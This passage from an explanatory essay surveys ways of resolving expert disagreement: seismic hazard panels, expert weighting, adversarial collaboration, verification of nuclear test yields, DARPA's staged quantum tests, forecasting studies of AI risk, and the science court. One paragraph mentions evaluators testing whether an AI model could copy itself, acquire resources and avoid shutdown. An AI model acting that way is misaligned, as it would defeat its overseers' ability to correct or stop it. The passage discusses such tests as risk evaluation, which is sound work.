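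Finally, someone has to take intellectual responsibility for the result and defend it. If an analyst simply averages five experts' numbers and the answer looks absurd, the analyst can blame the experts, and each expert can blame the other four. Under SSHAC's rules, the integrator has to explain why the final distribution is fair. In a Level 4 study, the panel shares this responsibility, and each expert is also responsible for their own judgement.

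### What the experts have to agree on

People often say that a panel should reach consensus without saying what its members should agree on. SSHAC distinguished four kinds of consensus. The examples below concern how often a large earthquake strikes a region.

| Type | What every expert accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same value or model | "It happens once in 1,000 years." |
| 2 | The same probability distribution | "There is a 50 percent chance that the true figure is 1,000 years and a 50 percent chance that it is 3,000." |
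| 3 | One distribution as a fair picture of the panel | "I believe it is 1,000 years, but the panel is evenly split between 1,000 and 3,000." |
| 4 | One distribution as a fair picture of the whole scientific community | "I believe it is 1,000 years, but about two-thirds of the field would say 3,000." |

The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) aimed for Type 4 consensus, in which the experts agree on how to represent the range of views across their whole field. Scientists who disagree about earthquakes may not settle the matter for decades, and a panel that has to reach a single answer may report agreement that doesn't exist because its members are tired or want to be polite. The same scientists can often describe the state of opinion in their field quite accurately. SSHAC also argued that a government making policy needs the knowledge of the whole informed community, of which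 the panel is only a sample.

Each expert gives their own evaluation and an estimate of what the community would conclude. The integrator builds the final distribution from both.

There are good reasons to doubt the second answer. The National Research Council panel was not sure that experts can judge the view of the whole informed community on every relevant issue. That community is also partly hypothetical. Its view is what other scientists would think if they had seen the same data and attended the same workshops, so nobody can check the experts' estimates of that view with a questionnaire.

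Even an accurate survey of expert opinion doesn't measure the probability that the opinion is right. A theory favoured by two-thirds of a field may have much less than a two-thirds chance of being true, particularly if most of its supporters learned it from the same few teachers. When an employer polls its own staff, as Anthropic has done on the automation of AI research, there is the further problem that all the respondents work for the same company.

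The wording of the goal has since changed for earthquake studies. The 2018 guidelines call for the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations" and don't mention how many people hold them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024 for subjects without guidelines of their own, still calls for the views of the technical community. A theory that one careful scientist defends well could get substantial weight under the first wording and very little under the second.

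### Who may give an outlier less weight

The hardest case for any panel is an expert whose answer is far from everyone else's. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would happen throughout the north-eastern United States.

Suppose that this expert sits on a panel of five and gives a probability of 1, while the other four say 0.001. Equal weights give

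(1 + 4 × 0.001) / 5 = 0.2008

One expert has raised the panel's answer two-hundredfold. If the integrator overruled that expert, the integrator's judgement would replace the panel's.

SSHAC's solution relies on the panel being a sample. The integrator asks all five how many other specialists would support the extreme view. If everyone, including the outlier, agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would, then one in five misrepresents the field. With a weight of one in a hundred, the answer is

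0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011

That is about 95 percent lower, but still eleven times what the other four believe, and nearly all of it comes from the outlier. The outlier's weight would have to fall to about one in a thousand before the outlier and the others contributed equally.

Other formulas don't remove the need for a decision. The median of the five answers is 0.001, which ignores the outlier. A geometric rule multiplies together the experts' probabilities that the earthquake will happen, separately multiplies their probabilities that it won't, and scales the two products to add up to 1. The outlier put the chance of no such earthquake at zero, which makes the second product zero and the combined probability 1, so a single expert who is certain overrides all the others.

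SSHAC let the integrator decide how to weight the experts' answers, within some limits. An expert counts as an outlier only if their answer is far from the others and they can't support it with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid. The second condition protects a lone scientist who has noticed something important. The integrator must also document and defend the decision.

The study's sponsor should not decide how much weight an outlying expert gets. The three organisations that paid for SSHAC wrote in their preface that they firmly supported giving a persistent outlier less weight. They had a sensible reason, since one badly supported opinion could otherwise determine the result. But one of the three, the Electric Power Research Institute, gets much of its money from electricity companies, which may have to pay for stronger plants if the estimated hazard is high.

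The rule also affects high and low outliers differently. If the outlying expert had given a probability of 0 instead of 1, equal weights would have produced 0.0008, hardly different from 0.001, and nobody would have discussed that expert's weight. In practice, therefore, reducing the weight of outliers will mostly reduce the estimated hazard, even if the integrator applies the rule fairly.

The two sides may not need to agree on an exact weight. If the owner must strengthen the plant when the probability is above 0.05, the break-even weight is about one in twenty.

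Under the 2024 guidance, integrators should preserve each expert's answer and document how outliers affect the result. If the answers are very far apart, they should report the different views separately so that others can test what happens under each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of future work includes having its staff determine whether unequal weights are acceptable and, if so, when.

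### Cost and stability

The committee hoped its procedure would give results that stayed stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared. The National Research Council panel was impressed by the facilitator/integrator idea and by the workshops where the committee tried it out. It also thought that the full version was too expensive for all but major critical facilities, and that some of the recommended statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified. The panel suggested that judgement might work at least as well when experts' views were hard to combine by formula.

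Practitioners have moved towards a cheaper version of the process. All the studies that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists as finished or under way since its previous guidance, in 2012, are at Level 3, which has workshops and debate but no separate panel of evaluators whose judgements must be combined. They include the reassessments that American plant operators carried out after the Fukushima disaster. Teams in Canada, South Africa, Spain and Japan have also used the process.

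This popularity shows that regulators and operators find the process useful, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are right. According to the guidelines, more participants and more interaction make a study more likely to capture the full range of defensible views. That is plausible, though some people who run such studies for a living helped write the guidelines. A direct test would give the same site to two separate teams and compare their results, as happened by accident with Livermore and the industry, but few sponsors will want to pay for two studies.

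Swiss experience suggests that a large panel does not guarantee a lasting answer. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of earthquake hazards at the country's nuclear sites, finished in 2004 and gave its experts equal weights. Its hazard estimates were higher than those of earlier studies, and Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, argued publicly that the method exaggerated the hazards. The operators paid for a second project to refine the results. In 2016 the Swiss regulator adopted new hazard values that used the second project's work on ground shaking but another group's model of where earthquakes start.

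Even a good study goes out of date. Under the 2018 guidelines, the owner of an old study first runs a small Level 1 study with the latest data and compares the two. Depending on the result, the owner can keep the old study, revise the part that has changed or replace it entirely. This lets owners check a result fairly often without paying for new workshops each time.

Smaller panels have had more ordinary problems. The 2024 guidance describes a panel on electrical fires that had to estimate how likely a fault was and how long it would last. The panel spent most of its time on likelihood, and its reviewers thought its estimate of duration probably understated the uncertainty. On another project, sponsors who came to observe joined in the technical discussion, which made the experts feel under pressure. Panel organisers should put the most important question first and give sponsors a fixed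 time to speak.

### Weighting experts by their record

SSHAC tries to make it reasonable to weight experts equally. Equal weights make sense if the experts are equally well informed and credible, and are either independent or about equally dependent on one another. Scientists who have read the same papers are not independent, so the workshops aim to give everybody the same data and arguments.

Equally informed people can differ in how well they judge uncertainty. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90 percent sure contain the right answer, the ranges often contain it only 30 to 60 percent of the time. Warning experts about overconfidence seems to have little effect. It helps more to ask for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate, and then to ask, "Suppose the truth turned out to be 10 percent above your highest value. Can you explain how?" An expert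 who can explain it should widen the range.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts and weighting their judgements by their results. His method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), mixes the real questions with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For a panel on drone readiness, the test questions could concern other drone fleets with good maintenance records. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one.

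Over 20 questions, about 1 true answer should fall below a perfectly calibrated expert's low value, 9 between the low and middle values, 9 between the middle and high values, and 1 above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored.

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
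|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.0009 |

Expert B's ranges missed the truth 9 times out of 20, when they should have missed it about twice. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor. Information scores usually differ much less between experts than calibration scores do, so Expert A will get nearly all the weight, even if B is more famous and gives narrower ranges.

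Weighting experts by their test results is another way to deal with an outlier, since an expert's weight doesn't depend on how many others agree. It also removes some of the integrator's discretion, although somebody still has to choose the test questions.

Cooke and Abigail Colson evaluated the method in 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them when tested on the same questions that had set the weights. Because reusing the questions favours performance weighting, they also set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting still did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand times.

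"Better" here means a higher score for accuracy and information combined. Equal weighting was more accurate on the questions held back for testing, but performance weighting scored higher overall because its ranges were much narrower. A company choosing between investments may well accept less accuracy in exchange for narrower ranges, but a regulator who mainly fears an unpleasant surprise might prefer the wider ones.

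In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen found no reliable advantage for performance weighting. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the experts' weights from the rest, and tested the combined forecast on the removed question. Cooke objected that this check was unfair to his method, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that same question. Colson and Cooke's test reduces this problem by removing several questions together, but Cooke has an obvious interest in the outcome.

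Other comparisons don't produce a clear winner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites a review by Clemen and Robert Winkler in which simple averages tended to perform quite well. It also cites a computer simulation by James Hammitt and Yifan Zhang in which equal weighting did worse than several alternatives. The simulation had only two experts, and both were well calibrated, which is true of few real panels.

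Perhaps the more serious difficulty is finding good test questions. Nobody can test a seismologist on a dozen earthquakes that each happen once in 10,000 years. The questions have to cover something related, such as the shaking recorded in recent small earthquakes, and skill at predicting that shaking may not carry over to the rare earthquakes. It seems reasonable to use both methods by holding the workshops, testing the experts, and calculating the result with equal weights and again with performance weights. If both results lead to the same decision, the organisers don't need to choose between the weightings.

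### Who has forecast AI well

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics, did about as badly as the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

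Some of the forecasts were much too low. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, whose forecasts were more bullish than most, expected AI models to score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 percent by September.

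The superforecasters' results support the worry about test questions, since their record in one field didn't carry over to another. A panel that excluded the company leaders would have done worse over these 18 months, which is evidence against ignoring a forecast because the forecaster profits from it. The leaders' stake is still a reason to check their figures.

Giving the company leaders most of the weight from now on would be a mistake. Cooke's score treats 20 questions as 20 separate tests, but revenue and mathematics scores both depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will get nearly all such questions right in a fast period and nearly all of them wrong in a slow one, so the results from eighteen months of rapid progress are closer to one test than to 20. A forecaster's ranges are also more informative than a single best guess, because a person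 who said 32 percent but gave a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 90 deserves more credit than one who made the same guess but thought 90 was impossible.

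## Getting opponents to agree on a test

Unlike a better way of averaging forecasts, a test might give the forecasters a reason to change their minds, but only if both sides commit themselves before they see the result. Otherwise Weber can blame a bad month for the clinic's drones on unusual weather, and Ortiz can dismiss a good month in the same way.

### Rules for working with an opponent

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents design a study together, run it, and publish the result under all their names. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports one such study and suggests rules for other collaborations.

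Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by how closely Linda resembled a typical feminist. Ralph Hertwig blamed the wording, at least in a version that asked how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". That phrase could mean everyone in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" can.

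Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to misread as including women who fit only one of the descriptions. He predicted that the conjunction error would disappear with this wording, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. She gave each phrase to a different group of students and asked how many of 100 women like Linda it described. Some groups also estimated unrelated categories, such as teachers.

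| Average estimate, out of 100 women | One other category | No other category | Five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Wording with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Wording with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The error persisted under the new wording when other categories were present, as Kahneman had predicted, but disappeared when they were absent, as Hertwig had predicted. Kahneman admitted that the disappearance was a complete surprise, but still considered Hertwig's explanation conclusively rejected. He suggested that students who saw only one phrase read it more carefully. Hertwig replied that the extra categories had lowered the estimates for bank tellers, and that it was too early to say the wording played no role.

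The following steps combine the rules that came out of this experience with those of the Adversarial Collaboration Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark.

1. Each side describes the other's position in terms the other accepts as fair.
2. If the disagreement is deep, they appoint an arbiter, who settles procedural disputes and controls the data.
3. They design a study that both consider a fair test. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little and explains how it would interpret unwelcome ones. The arbiter writes this down.
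4. They accept that the first study will probably be inconclusive and allow each side one more.
5. They work to deadlines, because delays cause quarrels.
6. They publish together whatever happens. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion of limited length. If one side withdraws, the arbiter can publish with the other.

These rules make it harder to rig a test or bury its result, but they don't stop people from reinterpreting the result. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture about his own experiences, Kahneman concluded that people don't change their minds. Mellers and colleagues therefore measure success by whether a collaboration produces surprises and new ideas to test.

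That may be enough for psychologists, but a clinic has to decide whether to buy the drones. It can instead ask both sides to agree on what it will do after each possible result. Ortiz can still believe the trial was lucky, but she can't reopen the purchase decision for that reason.

### Did the Soviet Union break the 150-kiloton limit?

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both countries said they were observing it in the meantime. From 1981, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) trace these accusations largely to one contested input to the yield estimates. They favoured a complete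 ban on testing, so they had a stake in showing that seismologists could measure explosions reliably.

American analysts estimated the size of a Soviet test from the seismic waves that reached stations abroad. They used a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction

Here *M* is the seismic magnitude and *q* is the yield in kilotons. *A* and *B* come from explosions of known yield, and the logarithm is to base 10. The American values were classified, but 0.75 is a reasonable figure for the slope, *B*. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. An error of 0.3 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.3 / 0.75) = 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

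The dispute was about the correction. The formula relied mostly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of a seismic wave. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits waves well, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. Analysts had known of the problem since the 1960s. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in 1965 in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well.

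In 1977, the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring agency agreed that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction. To avoid underestimating the yields, it recommended about half the correction the data suggested. Suppose the test sites differed by 0.3 magnitude units and the analysts subtracted only 0.15. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would then be estimated at 150 × 10^(0.15 / 0.75), or 238 kilotons. The smaller correction reduced the chance of missing a violation but raised the chance of mistaking a legal test for one.

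Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) put the number at about 10 out of more than 200, depending on the method, and found about as many American tests over the limit using the same methods. Random error would produce this result if both countries often tested close to the limit.

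Officials described the random error as a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield. A 300-kiloton test therefore has only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, though some officials told Congress that the error meant a test measured at 150 might really be 300. A government planning to cheat also can't know in advance which test will be underestimated that much. Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining different types of waves. Two independent methods, each with a factor of two, give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5.

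But averaging does not remove the error caused by a wrong correction. To remove it, the Americans needed an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site. The treaty required each country to hand over the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted the measurements. Many experts also saw little value in Soviet-supplied yields that nobody could check.

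### Measuring the explosion together

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests on site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX. They lowered a cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. They calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened and the properties of the rock.

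After the test in Kazakhstan, the Americans had their own measurement of the explosion's yield as well as its seismic magnitude, so the correction was the only unknown left in the formula. The Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, which corresponds to about 0.09 magnitude units. If the half and full corrections differed by 0.15, a single explosion could just about distinguish them, though random variation in its magnitude would make the result less certain. The Soviet Union also supplied the yields of five earlier tests.

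CORRTEX also relied on contested inputs. At a depth of 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which few milliseconds of data the analyst uses. For one American test of 62 kilotons, a wide time window gave an average of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gave 60. Analysts had learned which window to use from earlier tests in similar rock, but they had much less experience with Soviet rock.

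According to press reports, CORRTEX measured the American test in the Nevada experiment at between 155 and 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. The American ambassador said the yield was clearly below the limit. He may well have been right, since with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 a reading of 155 fits any yield from 119 to 202 kilotons, but Washington had not made the same allowance for Soviet tests.

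In February 1990, the government's annual report on Soviet compliance no longer alleged "likely" violations and referred only to what past evidence had suggested. In September, the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new verification rules. The experiment probably deserves only part of the credit, because the Cold War was ending. Outsiders also could not check the new correction, because Washington refused to publish the Soviet yields even though Moscow had given permission. They did get some evidence in 1989, when a Soviet journal printed the yields of many old tests. A Norwegian station had recorded four of the more recent tests, and its measurements matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3.

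The experiment could not settle whether to ban nuclear tests altogether, which van der Vink and Paine consider the real dispute. They quote a former Pentagon official who said that some of his colleagues liked CORRTEX because of its limitations. It works only when the other side announces a test and lets inspectors in, so it can't detect secret tests. Negotiators could also put off a complete ban for as long as they kept discussing it. Anyone proposing a joint test should therefore first ask each side what it would do differently if the result went against it. If a side would do nothing differently, its position doesn't depend on the question being tested.

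### A staged test for quantum computers

Evaluators can't measure the yield of a machine before it is built, but they can test a proposal in stages and stop when it fails. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, has tested proposals for quantum computers this way since 2024. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is meant to determine whether any company can build, by 2033, a "utility-scale" machine, which DARPA defines as one whose computational value exceeds its cost.

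| Stage | What the company has to show | Expected length | Maximum payment | Companies, 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A plausible concept for the whole machine | 6 months | $1 million | 2, including Google |
| B | A research plan that deals with the main risks | 12 months | $15 million | 7, including Quantinuum |
| C | Hardware that supports the claim that the machine can be built and will work | About 36 months | $300 million | 6, including IBM, IonQ and Microsoft |

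A government team reviews the designs and, in Stage C, tests components and prototypes. Under DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), the call for new applicants, the reviewers present their understanding of the design to the company near the end of Stage A, so both sides can find misunderstandings before the final report. The agency also limits its Stage C payments to half of what the company spends on developing the machine each year, so the company must risk its own money too. An organisation that wins a contract to help with the checking may be barred from entering as a competitor.

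The criterion sets a date and a cost limit but defines value less firmly. In its answers to applicants, DARPA says that it will generally measure value in dollars and expects the companies to describe how they would calculate it. The companies making the claim therefore supply a disputed input, and the reviewers will have to challenge it. Estimates of how many qubits are needed to break encryption don't help much here because they give the size of a machine, not the value of its work.

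The reviewers have become much more optimistic. Biometric Update's *The future of DARPA's quantum benchmarking initiative* reports that in April 2025 the programme's manager, Joe Altepeter, did not expect any company to pass all three stages. By December he thought that at least one more likely than not would, a change that surprised him, according to Jacobs's *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025*. His team had found "huge obstacles" in every design but none that ruled it out. In October 2026, four more companies joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in Stage C, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*.

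A sceptic who became more optimistic after seeing confidential designs is better evidence than a company's press release. But nobody has yet shown a machine that meets the criterion, and part of DARPA's reasoning is questionable. DARPA argues that because different designs face different obstacles, one of them will probably succeed. If six companies each have an independent 15 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85^6, or 62 percent. But all six share the risk that no use will be worth the cost. The call for applicants acknowledges that for most proposed uses, nobody has completed a rigorous comparison with the best ordinary computers. If there is a 30 percent chance that no use is worth the cost, the chance that at least one company succeeds falls to about 44 percent.

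Outsiders also learn little about failures. Of the 16 companies that DARPA (2025) named for Stage A in April 2025, 11 were still on its list of companies with active contracts in October 2026. A missing company may have failed, left, or been bought, or it may be waiting for its next contract.

### Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

Some disputes concern events so distant that no test can settle them directly. Opponents can still look for an earlier event that would shift their views. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts, tried this with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the outcome.

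The "concerned" group consisted of specialists who thought AI might well cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse nearly as bad. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The two groups read and debated each other's arguments and suggested questions whose answers would be known by 2030. They then estimated how likely each answer was and how it would change their view of the risk.

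The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that people had simply misunderstood each other. Disagreements about the next few years didn't explain much of the gap. One of the best questions was whether, before 2030, an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' answers implied that learning the result would close about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

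More of the gap came from what people expected in the longer run. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights this result, which suggests that many sceptics expected serious trouble to come later or more slowly, although the wider definition of harm must account for some of the agreement. If so, events before 2030 were unlikely to bring the two groups together.

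In 2025 the institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Models had already reached one of these levels when the study was published.

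Most of the forecasters did not expect a model to reach the level in the institute's question before 2030. But two research organisations, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, had been running the test on existing models. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, while virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. It outscored 94 percent of the virologists in direct comparisons. The institute concluded that a model had probably reached that level by April 2025.

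If the experts' earlier answers were accurate, they would now put the risk at around 1.5 percent. Later that year, the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was again 0.3 percent. The second panel had a different mix of people, so this doesn't prove that any individual broke a commitment, but it does suggest that people's answers to "what would you think if this happened?" can be a poor guide to what they think once it has.

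The second survey is a fairer check because the same people answered before and after a result. They predicted the outcome of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from AI. The median forecast was that 27 percent of those with AI would complete the main tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

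The range of estimates also narrowed noticeably. But the participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some may have moved towards the group rather than the evidence. An organiser can separate the two effects by collecting new estimates after participants see the result and again after they see each other's estimates.

### Choosing the test

The Forecasting Research Institute chose between questions by calculating how much each answer would change the participants' beliefs, and it published the code as *adversarial-collab*. Weber and Ortiz can do a simple version of this calculation by hand. Suppose they agree that the drones' true readiness is either 90 percent, which is good enough, or 80 percent, which isn't. Weber thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is good enough, and Ortiz thinks the chance is 20 percent.

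They could test one drone for 30 days and call 26 ready days a pass. A good drone would pass about 82 percent of the time and a bad one about 26 percent. If the drone passes, Weber's new estimate is

(0.9 × 0.82) / (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.26) = 97 percent

Or they could test two drones for 100 days each and require 172 ready days out of 200. If the days are independent, good drones would pass about 97 percent of the time and bad ones about 2 percent.

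| Result | Weber's estimate | Ortiz's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Short trial, pass | 97% | 45% | 52 points |
| Short trial, fail | 68% | 6% | 62 points |
| Long trial, pass | 99.8% | 93% | 7 points |
| Long trial, fail | 20% | 0.7% | 19 points |

If Weber and Ortiz would each support the purchase at any probability above 50 percent, the short trial can't end the argument, because Weber will vote yes and Ortiz no whatever happens. After the long trial, they will both vote yes or both vote no. The clinic would benefit from knowing this before it spends a month on the short trial. A bench test of the batteries would be cheaper still, but both expect the drones to pass, and if they do, the gap will stay near 70 points.

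The table also shows when commitments are inconsistent. Before the long trial, Weber should expect a pass about 88 percent of the time. His estimates after a pass and after a failure, weighted by those odds, average about 90 percent, his current estimate. If he said that a pass would make him more confident but a failure would leave him at 90 percent, he would contradict himself, and Ortiz could reasonably suspect that he already planned to explain away a failure.

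A test can be worth running even if it widens the gap between two estimates, particularly when one of them is tiny. For example, one person might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and a sceptic might put it at 0.12 percent. If both accept that some worrying result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, that result would raise their estimates to 71 percent and 1.2 percent. The gap would grow from 20 points to 70, although both had responded correctly to the same evidence. Scoring tests only by how much they narrow the gap would rule this one out. But the sceptic would now think the danger was ten times as great, and might support a precaution that the risk had seemed too small to justify.

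## Asking a panel or court to judge

Opponents who can't agree on a test, or who draw different conclusions from the same result, can ask a third party to judge. The island clinic could ask three engineers whether its two drones will deliver blood on enough days. Weber, who expects the drones to work, and Ortiz, who doesn't, would first have to agree on how the panel operates, and most of those choices could favour one of them.

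If the drone company appoints the engineers, Ortiz won't trust them. The clinic could appoint them itself, or Weber and Ortiz could each name one and let those two choose the third. The engineers who know most about drones have probably worked for companies that make them, while helicopter engineers have less to gain but know less about drones. The panel should judge how often the drones will fly, but not how often it is acceptable for patients to go without blood. The company might agree to show the panel its repair records only if they stay secret, in which case outsiders would have to take the panel's word for what they contain. Both sides also need a chance to correct a draft of the panel's report before it is published.

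Someone also has to decide whether the panel may question the inputs it receives. Suppose the clinic asks only whether Weber calculated correctly from his inputs. He did, so Ortiz would lose without anyone examining her objection that salt air will ground the drones more often. AI developers face the same choices when they invite outsiders to review their models.

### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a formal procedure for judging scientific disputes that affect public policy. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the idea to Kantrowitz's distrust of scientific advisory committees, whose members often had already made up their minds and did not answer to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the political and moral parts, and the people who argue a case from the people who judge it. He called the procedure the "Institution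 for Scientific Judgment", but a journalist nicknamed it the science court.

In 1976 a presidential task force worked out the details:

1. An advocate for each side, called a case manager, submits a list of scientific statements. The judges remove any that express a preference about policy.
2. Each case manager accepts or challenges the other's statements. The accepted ones go on a list of agreed facts.
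3. The case managers argue in public over the remaining statements, before judges who are experts in neighbouring fields. A referee enforces the rules.
4. The judges publish the agreed facts and their opinions on the challenged ones. Where nobody knows enough to decide, they say so and suggest research.

Kantrowitz explained in *Science Court Experiment* (1977) that the court would not recommend what the government should do. So in the clinic's case, the judges would strike out the claim that "the drones are reliable enough". Weber could instead submit that this drone model was ready on 90 percent of days at three inland airfields last year. Ortiz could accept that and add that nobody has kept records of it near the sea. If Weber accepted her statement too, they would have found the gap in the evidence before any judge spoke.

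About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the plan at a meeting in Virginia in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as its most famous critic but ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had also endorsed a trial, but Jimmy Carter became president that month and his staff had other priorities. Supporters later suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line in western Minnesota, but the court never met. Jurs found that nobody had tried the full procedure on a dispute of any size.

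Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, did try part of it. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) describes refereeing between scientists who disagreed about whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines are a health hazard. The two sides had been in the controversy for three years and had testified at the same hearings, but had never discussed their disagreement directly. Those who believed in the hazard sent him a list of factual claims. Their opponents objected that the claims were vague and untestable, and generally found a revised list much better. Revising claims in this way is useful because, as Mazur (1981) noticed, experts under attack tend to state their positions in ways that are hard to refute. Kantrowitz ran informal hearings at universities, including one on missile defence and one on the chemicals that leaked into Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State.

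In all these trials, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than they had thought. According to Mazur, none of the few remaining disputes could be settled, usually because the data did not exist. He concluded that the court did not need judges, only a referee to help the two sides write their lists. That probably goes too far, because in the argument over laser satellites, both supporters and critics had made mistakes in their calculations that competent judges could have ruled on.

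Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into taking part. A voluntary court will therefore have trouble getting both sides to participate.

### Can judges separate facts from values?

Some critics called the science court naive and others called it authoritarian. The main objection was that facts and values do not separate cleanly. For example, whether a judge concludes that the chemicals at Love Canal made the neighbours ill depends partly on which mistake the judge considers worse. Suppose illness is 20 percent more common there than elsewhere, and chance alone would produce a difference that large one time in ten. Given the same data, a judge who worries about false alarms will call the link unproven, and a judge who worries about missing a poison will call it likely.

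Mazur replied that all statements involve values to some degree, but most of those values do no harm. A value can stay if everyone in the dispute shares it or if it is too subtle to affect a practical decision. The court only has to remove values that lead supporters and opponents of a policy to report different facts. In his experience this was easy, because people could discuss whether the chemicals had caused illness without discussing what to do for the residents.

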